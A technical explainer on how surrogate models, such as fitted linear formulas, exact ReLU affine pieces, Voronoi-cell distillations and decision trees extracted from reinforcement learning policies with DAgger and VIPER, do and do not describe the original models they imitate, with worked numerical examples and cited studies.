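# Local rules of surrogate models and the rules the original model uses

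## What a surrogate's rule can claim about the original model

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, called the original model. The original model is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or billions of numerical parameters whose values come from training and mean little to a person. The surrogate is a linear formula, a small decision tree or something else short enough to read. Researchers in explainable AI fit surrogates to explain particular outputs of the original model.

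Many surrogates come from reinforcement learning, where the original model is a policy. At each step, an agent receives the state of its environment (a list of numbers such as the position and speed of a cart), takes an action and collects a reward. The policy is the function from states to actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 34 works that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy, and half of them use a decision tree.

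For any single input, a surrogate gives a local rule. Depending on the surrogate, the rule may be an affine formula (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), a path of yes-or-no tests through a tree, a short list of features with weights, or a split of the expected reward into parts. Suppose a driving policy brakes, and the local rule is "braking force = 0.8 × closing speed − 0.1 × distance". This formula correctly describes the surrogate because the surrogate uses it to compute its output. We can claim that it also describes the original network only to the extent that someone has checked.

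### How a surrogate is fitted

To build a surrogate, we run the original model on a chosen set of inputs and fit the simple model to the resulting input-output pairs by supervised learning. This doesn't require access to the original model's internals. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) gives this procedure for local surrogates, which take their inputs from the neighbourhood of the one to be explained, and adds an optional step that gives closer inputs more weight. For a policy, a natural choice of inputs is the visited states, which are the states the policy reaches when it acts.

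The choice of inputs deserves more attention than it usually gets. A companion paper, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), compares six methods that follow the same recipe but sample different inputs. LIME draws points from a normal distribution around the explained input. GSLS first finds the nearest point that the model puts in another class, then samples around that point. On one record from a standard dataset, LIME and another well-known method, KernelSHAP, gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that a practitioner has no way to choose between them. On a milder reading, both explanations may be correct answers to different questions, but then a reader needs to know which question each one answers, and the usual bar chart of feature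 weights omits this.

### Fidelity, complexity and coverage

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the original model on a stated set of inputs. For a classifier, or a policy with a few possible actions, it is the share of inputs on which the two agree. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it this way for a set of examples and adds a version that weights the examples by a probability distribution. For numerical outputs, a common choice is R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs to the variance of the original's outputs. A perfect match scores 1, and a surrogate no better than a constant scores about 0.

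A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) reports the fidelity of LIME and SHAP explanations for a model made of 100 decision trees, first on the training data and then on data with a shifted distribution. LIME's fidelity on bail records fell from 0.73 to 0.61. Across three datasets and both methods, fidelity fell by about 14 to 17 percent.

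Simplifying a surrogate can also make it less faithful to the original model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on a noisy version of the curve y = x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the curve closely, with an R² of 0.98. A straight line fitted to the network's outputs had an R² of −0.01, because the curve is symmetric about zero and its upward and downward slopes cancel. But the curve falls by about 2.8 for each unit of x near x = 3 and rises at the same rate near x = −3, so two short lines with opposite slopes would describe those stretches well.

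So fidelity and complexity trade off against a third quantity, which Poyiadzi and colleagues call coverage, meaning how much of the input space the surrogate has to describe. In a smaller region, a surrogate of the same complexity can reach higher fidelity, or a simpler one can reach the same fidelity. But the surrogate becomes less useful, since a formula that holds only in a tiny region gives a reader almost no information about any other input.

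Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted surrogates to a neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. They picked one input, drew circles of several radii around it, sampled 2,000 points uniformly from each circle, and fitted a logistic regression (a classifier with a straight boundary) to the network's outputs. The first feature had a positive coefficient in the widest circle and a negative one in the narrower circles. Agreement with the network improved as the circles shrank, until the two smallest gave nearly the same result. To see how much of this was sampling noise, they refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius on fresh, smaller samples, and the sign still changed. Whether a feature appears to push towards or away from a class can therefore depend on a radius that the software picked by default.

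A local rule needs a validity region, the set of inputs around the explained one on which the rule matches the original model within a stated tolerance. Coverage is the share of the inputs of interest that falls inside this region. A local rule can be short because it leaves most of the input space uncovered. Better methods of fitting rules can improve this trade-off between brevity and coverage but probably cannot eliminate it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) presents a trade-off, for explanations of any form, among the complexity of the environment, the performance of the AI, the complete faithfulness of the explanation and its interpretability.

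### Fidelity to a model and truth about the data

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's, even where the original model is wrong. Eshbaugh measured how far fidelity can diverge from accuracy, using a table of medical insurance costs. A small network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear regression on the same data reached 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions matched them with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, its R² was only 0.67, well below the plain regression's, although both are linear formulas over the same inputs.

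The data split or the fitting procedure probably widened that gap. If the surrogate were the exact least-squares fit to the network and every score came from the same records, the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would equal the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. A linear correction could then remove 0.11 of the 0.13 of variance that the network leaves unexplained, raising its score to about 0.98, which is hard to believe for real insurance data. The distinction itself still holds because it follows from the definitions.

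For a second dataset, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80 percent of the income distribution. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and about the same in the top tenth of incomes, which the network had not seen in training. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 lower in the top tenth. The network predicted poorly in the top tenth, but the fidelity score did not reveal this because it measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, not the actual prices.

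Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even if a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, it does not follow that the phenomenon works as the model does. For a driving policy, the corresponding mistake is to read a rule for when the policy brakes as a rule for when a car ought to brake.

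### Three claims of rising strength

A local rule can be read as any of several claims about the original model. The weakest is that the rule gives the same outputs as the model on a stated set of inputs. A stronger claim is that the rule responds as the model does when someone changes the inputs. The strongest is that the rule describes the model's mechanism, meaning that it goes through the same intermediate steps.

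*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) sets up similar tests for language models and compares the progression to Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which ranks observing a system below intervening on it. The paper examines whether an openly available language model can stand in for a closed one, rather than whether a simple model can, but the same ordering applies, and success at one level still need not extend to the next. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the median agreement between pairs of models was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for responses to the deletion of a sentence, though most of that gap closed when the comparison was limited to questions with the same correct answer.

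Published evaluation methods mostly test the weaker claim, that a surrogate matches the model's outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 works that propose metrics for explanations. For readable surrogates, 34 of these works have a metric for faithfulness to the model's outputs, and three have one for faithfulness to its internal workings.

The claim that a surrogate responds to input changes as the original model does is closely related to the claim that their outputs match. Let f be the original model and g the surrogate. When an input changes from x to x′, the model's response is f(x′) − f(x), and the surrogate's is g(x′) − g(x). If f and g agree at x, their responses are equal exactly when they also agree at x′. So for a surrogate that already matches the model at the starting inputs, agreeing on responses means agreeing on outputs at the changed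 inputs too. Testing this requires only the ability to run the model on inputs of one's choosing.

Approximate agreement is riskier to rely on. Suppose the model's outputs range from 0 to 10 and the surrogate is never off by more than 0.1, which most people would call excellent. A small change of input raises the model's output by 0.1. The surrogate's error may be +0.1 before the change and −0.1 after it, so its own output falls by 0.1. The surrogate is within tolerance at both inputs but gets the direction of the effect wrong. To support a claim about how the model responds to a change of input, the tolerance has to be small compared with the response, not just with the full range of outputs.

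### Equal outputs from different inputs

The gap between matching outputs and matching responses is widest when two inputs move together. Take a policy that receives two readings of a vehicle's speed, p from a wheel sensor and q from a satellite receiver. Its output, a braking force, is simply p. On every visited state the two readings agree, so q = p. Now consider all surrogates of the form

g(p, q) = wp + (1 − w)q.

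On the visited states this equals wp + (1 − w)p = p for any w, so every one of these surrogates has perfect fidelity. With w = 1 the rule uses only the wheel sensor, as the policy does. With w = 0 it uses only the satellite receiver, and with w = 2 it becomes 2p − q, which gives the satellite reading a negative weight.

The fitting software determines which value of w a researcher gets. A penalty on the sum of squared weights selects w = ½. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, a common way to get short rules, is the same for every w between 0 and 1, so the choice depends on some detail of the algorithm. Collecting more visited states does not help, and neither does running the surrogate in place of the policy. The surrogate takes the same action as the policy in every visited state, so from the same starting points it reaches the same states, where the two readings still agree.

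A single query that changes q alone is enough to identify the right rule among infinitely many, though it uses an input the policy would never have received. Suppose p = q = 2 and we raise q to 3. The policy still outputs 2, while the surrogate outputs 3 − w, which is 2 for w = 1, 2.5 for w = ½ and 3 for w = 0, so only w = 1 matches the policy.

Real features are rarely identical, but strong correlation has much the same effect. *How do I fool you?* (2019) points out that an explanation can reach high fidelity while using entirely different features from the original model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) applies the point to COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS and accused COMPAS of depending on race because the linear model did. The linear model may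 have used race in place of something correlated with it, so its dependence on race does not establish whether COMPAS depended on race.

If p and q always agree, any value of w will do for predicting the policy's behaviour in familiar conditions. Which of the two the policy uses starts to matter when the satellite receiver fails. Oh and Jin describe a medical version, in which a network diagnoses disease from X-ray images and patients with the disease always lie differently on the table. A sick patient who lay as healthy patients do would show whether the network relies on signs of the disease or on posture. By assumption there are no such patients, so someone has to create the case, for instance by editing an image.

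The drawback is that training never constrained the network's output on inputs where p and q differ, so its response there may be an accident of extrapolation. That response is still a fact about the network, but whether it bears on anything the network will do in use depends on how plausible the changed input is.

### Equal functions with different steps

Suppose now that a surrogate passes every such test and agrees with the original model on all possible inputs. The claim about intermediate steps can still be false. Two very small networks show this. Their building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Network A has one hidden unit and computes

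A(p) = ReLU(p).

Network B has two hidden units and computes

B(p) = ReLU(3p) − ReLU(2p).

For positive p, network B gives 3p − 2p = p. For zero or negative p, both of its units give zero. The two networks therefore give the same output for every p, so no choice of inputs can distinguish them.

Removing a hidden unit (fixing its output at zero) distinguishes the two networks. At p = 1 both networks output 1. Without its only unit, network A outputs 0. Network B outputs 3 if it loses the unit that computes ReLU(2p), and −2 if it loses the other. The rule "output p when p is positive, otherwise zero" exactly describes the function both networks compute. It also describes the steps in network A, but it leaves out the subtraction in network B.

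The difference doesn't matter to someone who only runs the networks, but it matters to anyone who prunes units to save computation, edits a unit to change a behaviour, or monitors one as a warning signal. In network B, a monitor on the unit that computes ReLU(3p) would record three times the value that reaches the output.

Oh and Jin observe that two systems can share a structure at one level of detail, such as which parts they have and how those parts are connected, but differ in how each part works. Networks A and B, for example, both clip negative values to zero but use different numbers of units to do it. A claim that two models take the same steps is therefore incomplete until it specifies which steps are supposed to correspond, and testing it requires access to the original model's internals.

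## Local affine pieces: the network's own and the surrogate's

The internals of a network built from ReLUs give an affine formula that equals the network's output exactly throughout a region around the explained input. Calculating this formula requires no fitting and also gives the edges of the region. A linear surrogate has the same form, so the two are easy to confuse, but its coefficients are fitted to a sample of the network's outputs, and the two formulas support very different claims.

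### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

Each layer of a ReLU network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants. A hidden unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive if the ReLU sets the sum to zero. As long as a unit stays in one state, its output is an affine function of its inputs. If every hidden unit keeps its state, the whole network is a composition of affine functions, so it is affine too.

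The list of active units for an input is its activation pattern. The network applies the same affine formula to all inputs that share a pattern, so the patterns divide the input space into regions with one affine piece each. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to convolutions, pooling, residual connections and units that keep a small slope below zero. The argument fails for smooth units such as tanh, whose slope changes everywhere, so a network made of them has no exact affine pieces.

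### Deriving the piece for one input

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of two units each. The output of hidden unit i is hᵢ. The network's output is 3h₃ + 5h₄, and the input to explain is (2, 1).

| Unit | Sum it receives | Value at (2, 1) | State | Condition for keeping that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 4 | active | 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 |
| 2 | x₂ − x₁ | −1 | inactive | x₂ ≤ x₁ |
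| 3 | h₁ − 2h₂ + 1 | 5 | active | 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 |
| 4 | h₁ + h₂ − 6 | −2 | inactive | 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7 |

Unit 2 is inactive, so h₂ = 0 and unit 3 receives h₁ + 1, which is 2x₁ + x₂. Unit 4 is also inactive, so the output is 3h₃, or 6x₁ + 3x₂. At (2, 1) this gives 15, which matches the network's output. The formula is exact wherever all four conditions in the last column hold.

The general calculation repeats these steps with matrices. Let Wₖ and bₖ be the weights and constants of layer k, and let Dₖ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in that layer and a 0 for each inactive one. The sums that enter layer k are then Mₖx + cₖ, where

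M₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁,

Mₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁ and cₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁cₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

At the output layer, M holds the coefficients of the piece and c is its offset. Each hidden unit contributes one inequality, which requires its row of Mₖx + cₖ to be at least zero if the unit is active and at most zero if it is inactive. Together the inequalities define a polytope, a convex region with flat faces. Standard software can compute the coefficients faster, because they are the gradient of the network's output at the explained input. The offset is the output minus each coefficient times its input value, here 15 − 6·2 − 3·1 = 0.

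Inside its polytope, this rule has perfect fidelity and correctly predicts how the output changes when the input moves within the polytope. The rule is derived without sampling, so it doesn't depend on how inputs are sampled.

### What the exact piece leaves out

The formula 6x₁ + 3x₂ does not show how the hidden units produce the 6 and the 3. Each coefficient is a sum over all paths from that input to the output through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. At (2, 1), the only such path from x₁ goes through units 1 and 3 and contributes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units each has up to 4,096 such paths for each input, and large contributions can cancel.

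The formula also doesn't describe the network on the other side of the boundary. If x₂ rises above x₁, unit 2 becomes active and the output becomes 12x₁ − 3x₂. The two formulas agree on the line x₁ = x₂ because a ReLU network is continuous, but the effect of x₂ has changed sign. At (2, 2.4), the original formula gives 19.2, while the network outputs 16.8. The new coefficient of −3 is the sum of +3 from the path through unit 1 and −6 from the path through unit 2. Deleting unit 2 would therefore change the coefficient from −3 to +3, which can't be predicted from the formula alone.

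To find the neighbouring formula, one flips the state of a single unit and repeats the multiplication, which takes little computation. The new pattern must occur for some input. Wei and colleagues use this method to list every region in a bounded part of the input space, crossing one face after another until they find no new regions.

### Turning a polytope into an explanation

In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use the network's exact affine pieces to answer questions about a policy that picks the action with the highest output. They work with the policy itself because a distilled copy (a surrogate trained on the policy's actions) is not guaranteed to reflect the original. For a question such as "why did it brake?", they take the polytope around the current state and add the inequalities that make braking score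 higher than every other action. These inequalities are also linear, because every output is affine inside the polytope.

They then shorten the list by removing inequalities that the others already imply, which they check with a linear program (the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints). In the example above, the condition for unit 3, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, follows from 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so they remove it. The shorter list still describes the same region, but it is misleading for anyone who reads it as an account of the computation, because near (2, 1) the entire output passes through unit 3.

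To answer "Why did it not steer?", the algorithm has to search. If steering scores highest somewhere in the same polytope, the answer is the inequality that compares the two actions' scores. Otherwise the algorithm flips one unit's state, then two, then three, until it reaches a polytope in which steering scores highest, and it returns the conditions that differ. In the worst case, the number of patterns to try doubles with every hidden unit. Woods and colleagues call the result the nearest polytope, but they measure nearness by the number of flipped units, so a polytope one flip away may require a larger change of input than one that is three flips away and just past a corner.

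These explanations are exact but hard to read. Before shortening, a policy with 128 hidden units needs 128 inequalities, each of which may involve every input. Woods and colleagues concede that users may find the explanations unsatisfying, and they did not test them on users. They suggest instead giving the polytope's corners, or the range of each input, which is far shorter. But the ranges describe a larger box around the polytope. In the example, with inputs no smaller than zero, x₁ ranges from 1/3 to 3.5 and x₂ from 0 to 7/3. The point (1, 2) satisfies both ranges but lies outside the polytope, and there the formula gives 12 while the network gives 6.

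### How many pieces a policy crosses

The usefulness of an exact piece depends on how soon the policy leaves it. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using policies trained on four simulated robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 hidden units, five times each. To count regions, they joined each visited state to the next with a straight line and worked through the network layer by layer, locating every point on the line where a unit switches on or off. The count is exact for the line, but it includes regions that the policy skips between time steps.

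They hypothesized that training might create more regions in the parts of the state space a policy visits often, allowing finer control there. The effect was small. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose state has 17 numbers, the number of regions along the final policy's path grew by about 50 percent over training. Paths made by random actions ended up with a similar density of regions. Density depended mainly on the number of hidden units and was somewhat higher in deeper networks.

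If a network's size largely determines how many region boundaries it has, a boundary close to the explained state is weak evidence that anything about the task changes there. The boundary may only mark where one of the network's many units crosses zero.

The theoretical limits on the number of pieces are far higher than the measured counts. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), which counts pieces exactly along lines through the input space of small ReLU networks, uses an upper bound found by adding one to each layer's width and multiplying the results. For three layers of 64 units, the bound is 65³, or 274,625 pieces on a single line. Cohan and colleagues found that counts on random lines through the origin stayed roughly constant during training. This is consistent with earlier work on image classifiers that found about one crossing per hidden unit, which would be about 192 for the same network.

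Listing every region is harder, because the number of regions grows with the dimension of the input. By the bound that Wei and colleagues use, a single layer of 64 units can divide a two-dimensional state space into at most 2,081 regions, and HalfCheetah's 17-dimensional state space into at most about 2 × 10¹⁵. Finding the one piece around a given state takes little computation in both cases.

Evidence on policies remains thin. The only reinforcement learning study that Wei and colleagues describe in their review of how regions evolve is by Cohan and colleagues, and its main tasks are all forms of locomotion. In a smaller experiment, Cohan and colleagues trained networks of the same shapes to imitate the HalfCheetah policies from recorded actions, until the copies earned similar returns (total rewards per episode). The copies crossed significantly fewer regions than the originals, though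 part of the gap may be because their random starting weights were chosen differently. Still, a copy can match the original's architecture and roughly match its return without having the same pieces, so exact formulas taken from the copy describe the copy and not necessarily the original.

### A line fitted across two pieces

The alternative to reading a piece from the weights is to fit one to samples. A very small network shows what happens when the samples straddle a boundary. Let

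f(p) = ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p) = |p|.

The network has two exact pieces, with slope +1 for positive p and −1 for negative p. Now suppose a researcher samples p uniformly between −1 and 3 and fits a line by least squares. The slope of such a line is the covariance of p and |p| divided by the variance of p. The mean of p is 1 and its variance is 4/3. The mean of |p| is 5/4 and the mean of p·|p| is 13/6, so the covariance is 13/6 − 5/4 = 11/12. This gives a slope of 11/16 and an intercept of 5/4 − 11/16 = 9/16:

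g(p) = 0.6875p + 0.5625.

The line's slope of 0.6875 does not occur anywhere in the network, and at p = −1 the line gives −0.125, although |p| is never negative. Its R² is still about 0.82, which many people would accept.

For uniform samples, the fitted slope is a weighted average of the network's own slopes. The weight at each point is proportional to (p + 1)(3 − p), which peaks in the middle of the sampled interval and vanishes at its ends. The positive piece has 27/32 of the weight and the negative piece has 5/32, so the fitted slope is 27/32 − 5/32 = 0.6875. The negative piece covers a quarter of the interval but has less than a sixth of the weight because it is at one end, where the weights are small.

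It follows that the coefficient changes with the interval, even when the explained input stays the same. Take p = 0.6:

| Sampled interval | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | 0.6875 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 |
| −3 to 1 | −0.6875 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 1 |

These values assume unlimited samples, so more data will not make them agree. The fit recovers the network's formula only on the last interval, which is the only one that lies within a single piece. LIME's default weighting of nearby samples changes the average, but the result is still an average.

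A surrogate's fitted line is sometimes a better explanation than the network's exact piece. For example, a network's slope might alternate between +3 and −1 on strips 0.01 wide, so that its output rises by 1 for each unit of input overall. The exact piece at any point has a slope of 3 or −1 and can't predict the output beyond its strip, while a line fitted over an interval of length 1 has a slope close to 1. The fitted line is therefore better for predicting the effect of a change of 0.5, but it would be a mistake to report its slope as one of the network's own.

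### Voronoi cells fitted to a policy

A single affine formula is too crude for most policies, so some methods fit many, each to its own part of the state space. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) do this for a policy trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as forces. They divide the state space into Voronoi cells. Each cell has a reference state, called a codeword, and contains all the states closer to that codeword than to any other. Each cell has its own affine formula for the action.

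The method starts with a single cell, whose codeword is the first state of the first episode. It then runs the TD3 policy and adds each visited state, with the action taken, to the training data of the cell that contains that state. After each episode, it updates every cell's formula by gradient descent on the squared error over that cell's data.

At regular intervals the algorithm steps through the latest episode and keeps a running average of the imitation error inside the current cell. If the average exceeds a threshold at some state, and that state is far enough from the cell's codeword, the state becomes the codeword of a new cell with a fresh formula. To decide on merges, the algorithm compares the coefficients of neighbouring cells, without using imitation error, and removes one of the cells if the largest difference is small. After a split or a merge, it clears the data of nearby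 cells because their borders have moved. Towards the end it freezes the borders and trains only the formulas.

Deproost and colleagues tested the method in two environments where the state is two numbers. In SimpleGoal, an agent must cross a square to reach a corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. In MountainCarContinuous, a car rocks back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. They repeated the distillation many times from the same TD3 policy and ran each distilled policy from 1,000 random starting points.

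| Environment | Cells in the best distilled policy | Mean return, TD3 | Mean return, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 13 | 16.60 | 12.66 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 32 | 93.48 | 93.53 |

In SimpleGoal the typical run was only a little worse, with a median return of 15.4 against 17.0. The mean fell mostly because of about 11,000 outlying runs, roughly one in seven, whose return averaged −8. Deproost and colleagues report that the distilled agent fails to avoid the pit from several important states around it. An average over mostly successful runs can hide failures in the states where the formulas matter most.

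The mountain car result counts against the claim by Woods and colleagues that a distilled policy necessarily performs much worse than its original. But equal return is a weak sign of fidelity, since different actions can earn the same reward. Deproost and colleagues don't quantify how often, or how closely, the distilled actions match the TD3 policy's. Their plots show that the distilled policy pushes the car backwards in a much smaller part of the state space than the TD3 policy does. Its slightly higher mean return also suggests that the two policies differ, because a perfect copy would have earned the same.

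Nothing in the method would make the borders between cells match those between the network's own regions. Each border lies where two codewords are equally far away, and a codeword is a state at which the running error happened to pass a threshold in one episode. The method measures distance as the sum of the absolute differences along each axis, so in two dimensions the borders consist of horizontal, vertical and 45-degree segments, while the boundaries of a ReLU network can run at any angle. Deproost and colleagues did not compute the network's regions, so they have no measure of the overlap. A standard TD3 network would probably have far more than 13 regions in the square.

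The published formulas also contain jumps that a continuous network cannot have. Two neighbouring cells in SimpleGoal have codewords at (0.407, 0.150) and (0.583, 0.303), just below the pit. An action has a horizontal and a vertical component, each between −1 and 1, and the agent moves by a tenth of each. At the midpoint between the two codewords, the first cell's formula gives the action (−0.28, −1), and the second cell's gives (−1, 0.23). An agent on one side of the border therefore heads down, while an agent just across it heads left and slightly up. The TD3 policy may well turn sharply in the same area, since Deproost and colleagues note that it does so in places, but it has to pass through the directions in between.

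We can still learn something about the policy's outputs from a cell border. The border suggests that one affine formula, trained for a limited time, did not imitate the policy well enough across both sides. This inference depends on the error threshold and the minimum distance, which Deproost and colleagues chose ad hoc. They also acknowledge that people will find the cells hard to interpret, because each cell's extent depends on the positions of all its neighbours.

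### Controllers whose pieces are the controller

In one branch of control engineering, the controller itself runs the affine pieces, so they are not a surrogate. Model predictive control chooses each action by using a model of the system to look a fixed number of steps ahead and minimise a cost under constraints. If the model and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the best action is a piecewise affine function of the state. Explicit model predictive control computes all the pieces in advance. The controller then looks up the polytope that contains the current state and applies that polytope's formula.

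A one-step example shows where the pieces come from. The state is a number x, the action u must lie between −1 and 1, and the next state is x + u. The controller minimises (x + u)² + u². Without the limits on u, setting the derivative to zero gives u = −x/2. With them, the rule is u = −x/2 for x between −2 and 2, u = −1 above that range and u = 1 below it. The boundaries at −2 and 2 are the states where the action reaches its limit, so an engineer can explain them in terms of the control problem. In a trained network, a boundary marks where a hidden unit crosses zero, which may mean nothing outside the network.

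An exact set of pieces can still be very large. In *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) computed a controller for two masses on springs that looks seven steps ahead, and it had 2,317 regions. A controller for a pendulum on a cart had 1,638. The formula in each region is a true local rule of the controller, but a list of 2,317 formulas hardly explains the whole. According to Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, the computation needed to find the pieces limits the approach to small systems and short horizons. They instead train a neural policy directly on the control objective.

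Karg and Lucia train a neural network to imitate the explicit controller and replace it, so the network is the surrogate and the readable control law is the original. They prove that a suitable set of ReLU networks can represent any such law exactly. The networks they trained for the two larger systems were approximations. The masses took 1.5 percent longer to settle than under the exact law, and the pendulum took 3.8 percent longer. For a toy system with five regions, they trained until the largest error was below 0.001 and counted that as exact. An error that small can be ignored for control, but it doesn't show whether the network has the same pieces as the law, since a function can stay within 0.001 of the law everywhere and still have slopes that are off by 1 on strips 0.001 wide.

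## Decision paths in trees distilled from a policy

A decision tree also divides the state space into pieces. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold, so the pieces are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Each leaf corresponds to one box and gives an action, which in most trees is the same throughout the box. The local rule for a state is its decision path, the list of tests from the root to the state's leaf. A path such as "distance ≤ 12, closing speed > 3, so brake" describes how the tree reaches an action, though it can read like the network's reasoning. The fitting procedure chose the tests using only a record of states and the network's actions in them.

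### Fitting a tree to a policy

The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which fits the tree only to the states the original policy visits. The tree often fails once it replaces the policy. For example, a small steering error can put a car near the edge of the road, where the original policy never drives. The training data contain no examples of recovering from there, so another error becomes more likely.

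Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). For a tree, it works like this:

1. Run the original policy and record the visited states with its actions.
2. Fit a tree to the recorded pairs.
3. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
4. Label each of these states with the action the original policy would take there.
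5. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new tree to all of them, and go back to step 3.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the training data adapt over DAgger's rounds to the states the learner reaches. This makes the tree a better controller, but the benefit is less clear for someone who wants to understand the original policy. The policy never reaches many of the added states, and a tree of limited size has to use some of its splits on them. A DAgger tree can therefore match the policy less closely on the states the policy visits than a cloned tree of the same size does.

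### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger in its usual form counts every wrong action equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show with a corridor example that this can favour the worse imitator. In a version with nine cells on each side of the start, a hatch in the cell next to the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end gives 29.5. The original policy walks left and goes down the hatch. A policy that always moves left agrees with the original in nine of the ten states it visits, but walks past the hatch and earns nothing. A policy that always moves right agrees in only one of its ten states but earns 29.5.

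Their algorithm, VIPER, adds weights to DAgger. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the original policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the same quantity for the original policy's own action. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst available action. In each round VIPER draws a new training set from the collected data, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and fits a tree to it. After the last round it keeps the best tree of all the rounds. On an empty road, where every steering action is worth between 99.8 and 100, a state has a weight of 0.2. At a cliff edge where one action is worth 0, the weight is 100, so VIPER draws the cliff state 500 times as often.

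The weight depends on the worst action even if the tree would make a milder mistake. If three actions have values of 100, 99 and 0, choosing the second loses only 1, but the state still has a weight of 100. Some networks have no Q-function because their training adjusts action probabilities directly. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q. The weight then measures how uneven the probabilities are. A harmless state where the network strongly favors one action can therefore get more weight than a state at the cliff edge where the probabilities are closer together.

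In the video game Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, while the smallest such DAgger tree had 7,967. Both trees imitate the same network and play perfectly, so the network's play only partly determines a tree's decision paths. The network takes screen images as input, whereas the trees test the position and speed of the ball and paddle, so the network could not make any of the trees' comparisons directly on its inputs.

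Weighting also affects which paths a reader can trust. VIPER gives little weight to states where a wrong action does little harm. This suits a controller, but it makes the path for a routine decision less reliable, because such states had little influence on how the tree was fitted.

### Where a path's tests come from

VIPER and most other methods fit trees with CART, a greedy algorithm. At each node, CART tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that best separates the actions, without considering later splits. It stops splitting when a leaf contains a single action or when the tree reaches a depth limit.

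The thresholds depend on which states are in the data. Suppose a policy brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than 10 metres, and the recorded distances nearest to that limit are 7 and 12. Any threshold between them separates the data, and standard software picks the midpoint, 9.5. At 9.8 metres the policy brakes but the tree does not. If another batch of episodes contains a distance of 9, the threshold moves to 10.5. Printed trees usually omit the gap between the training states on either side of a threshold, although that gap shows how precisely the data determine the threshold.

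Greedy splitting can also put a feature that the policy ignores on a decision path. Suppose a policy acts when exactly one of two switches, x₁ and x₂, is on, and all four combinations are equally common. A third signal, x₃, matches the policy's action in 70 percent of states but has no effect on it. Splitting on x₁ or x₂ alone leaves an even mix of actions on both sides, so CART splits on x₃ first. With a depth limit of two, the tree agrees with the policy 70 percent of the time, although a tree that tests only x₁ and x₂ would agree every time. With a limit of three, the greedy tree also agrees every time, but every path in it still begins with x₃. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not have the best trade-off between size and performance.

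The absence of a feature from a path is just as hard to interpret. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to distil a policy into a decision tree, then have a language model explain the path for a given state. In one example, an engineer in a rescue game can explore rooms or clear rubble. The path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the engineer is choosing to ignore visible rubble. They are probably right, because the engineer follows hand-written rules that put exploration first. The inference would be unsafe for a neural policy, because the depth limit may have cut off a test for rubble, or a correlated feature may have replaced it. Moving the rubble and querying the policy again would show whether rubble affects its choice.

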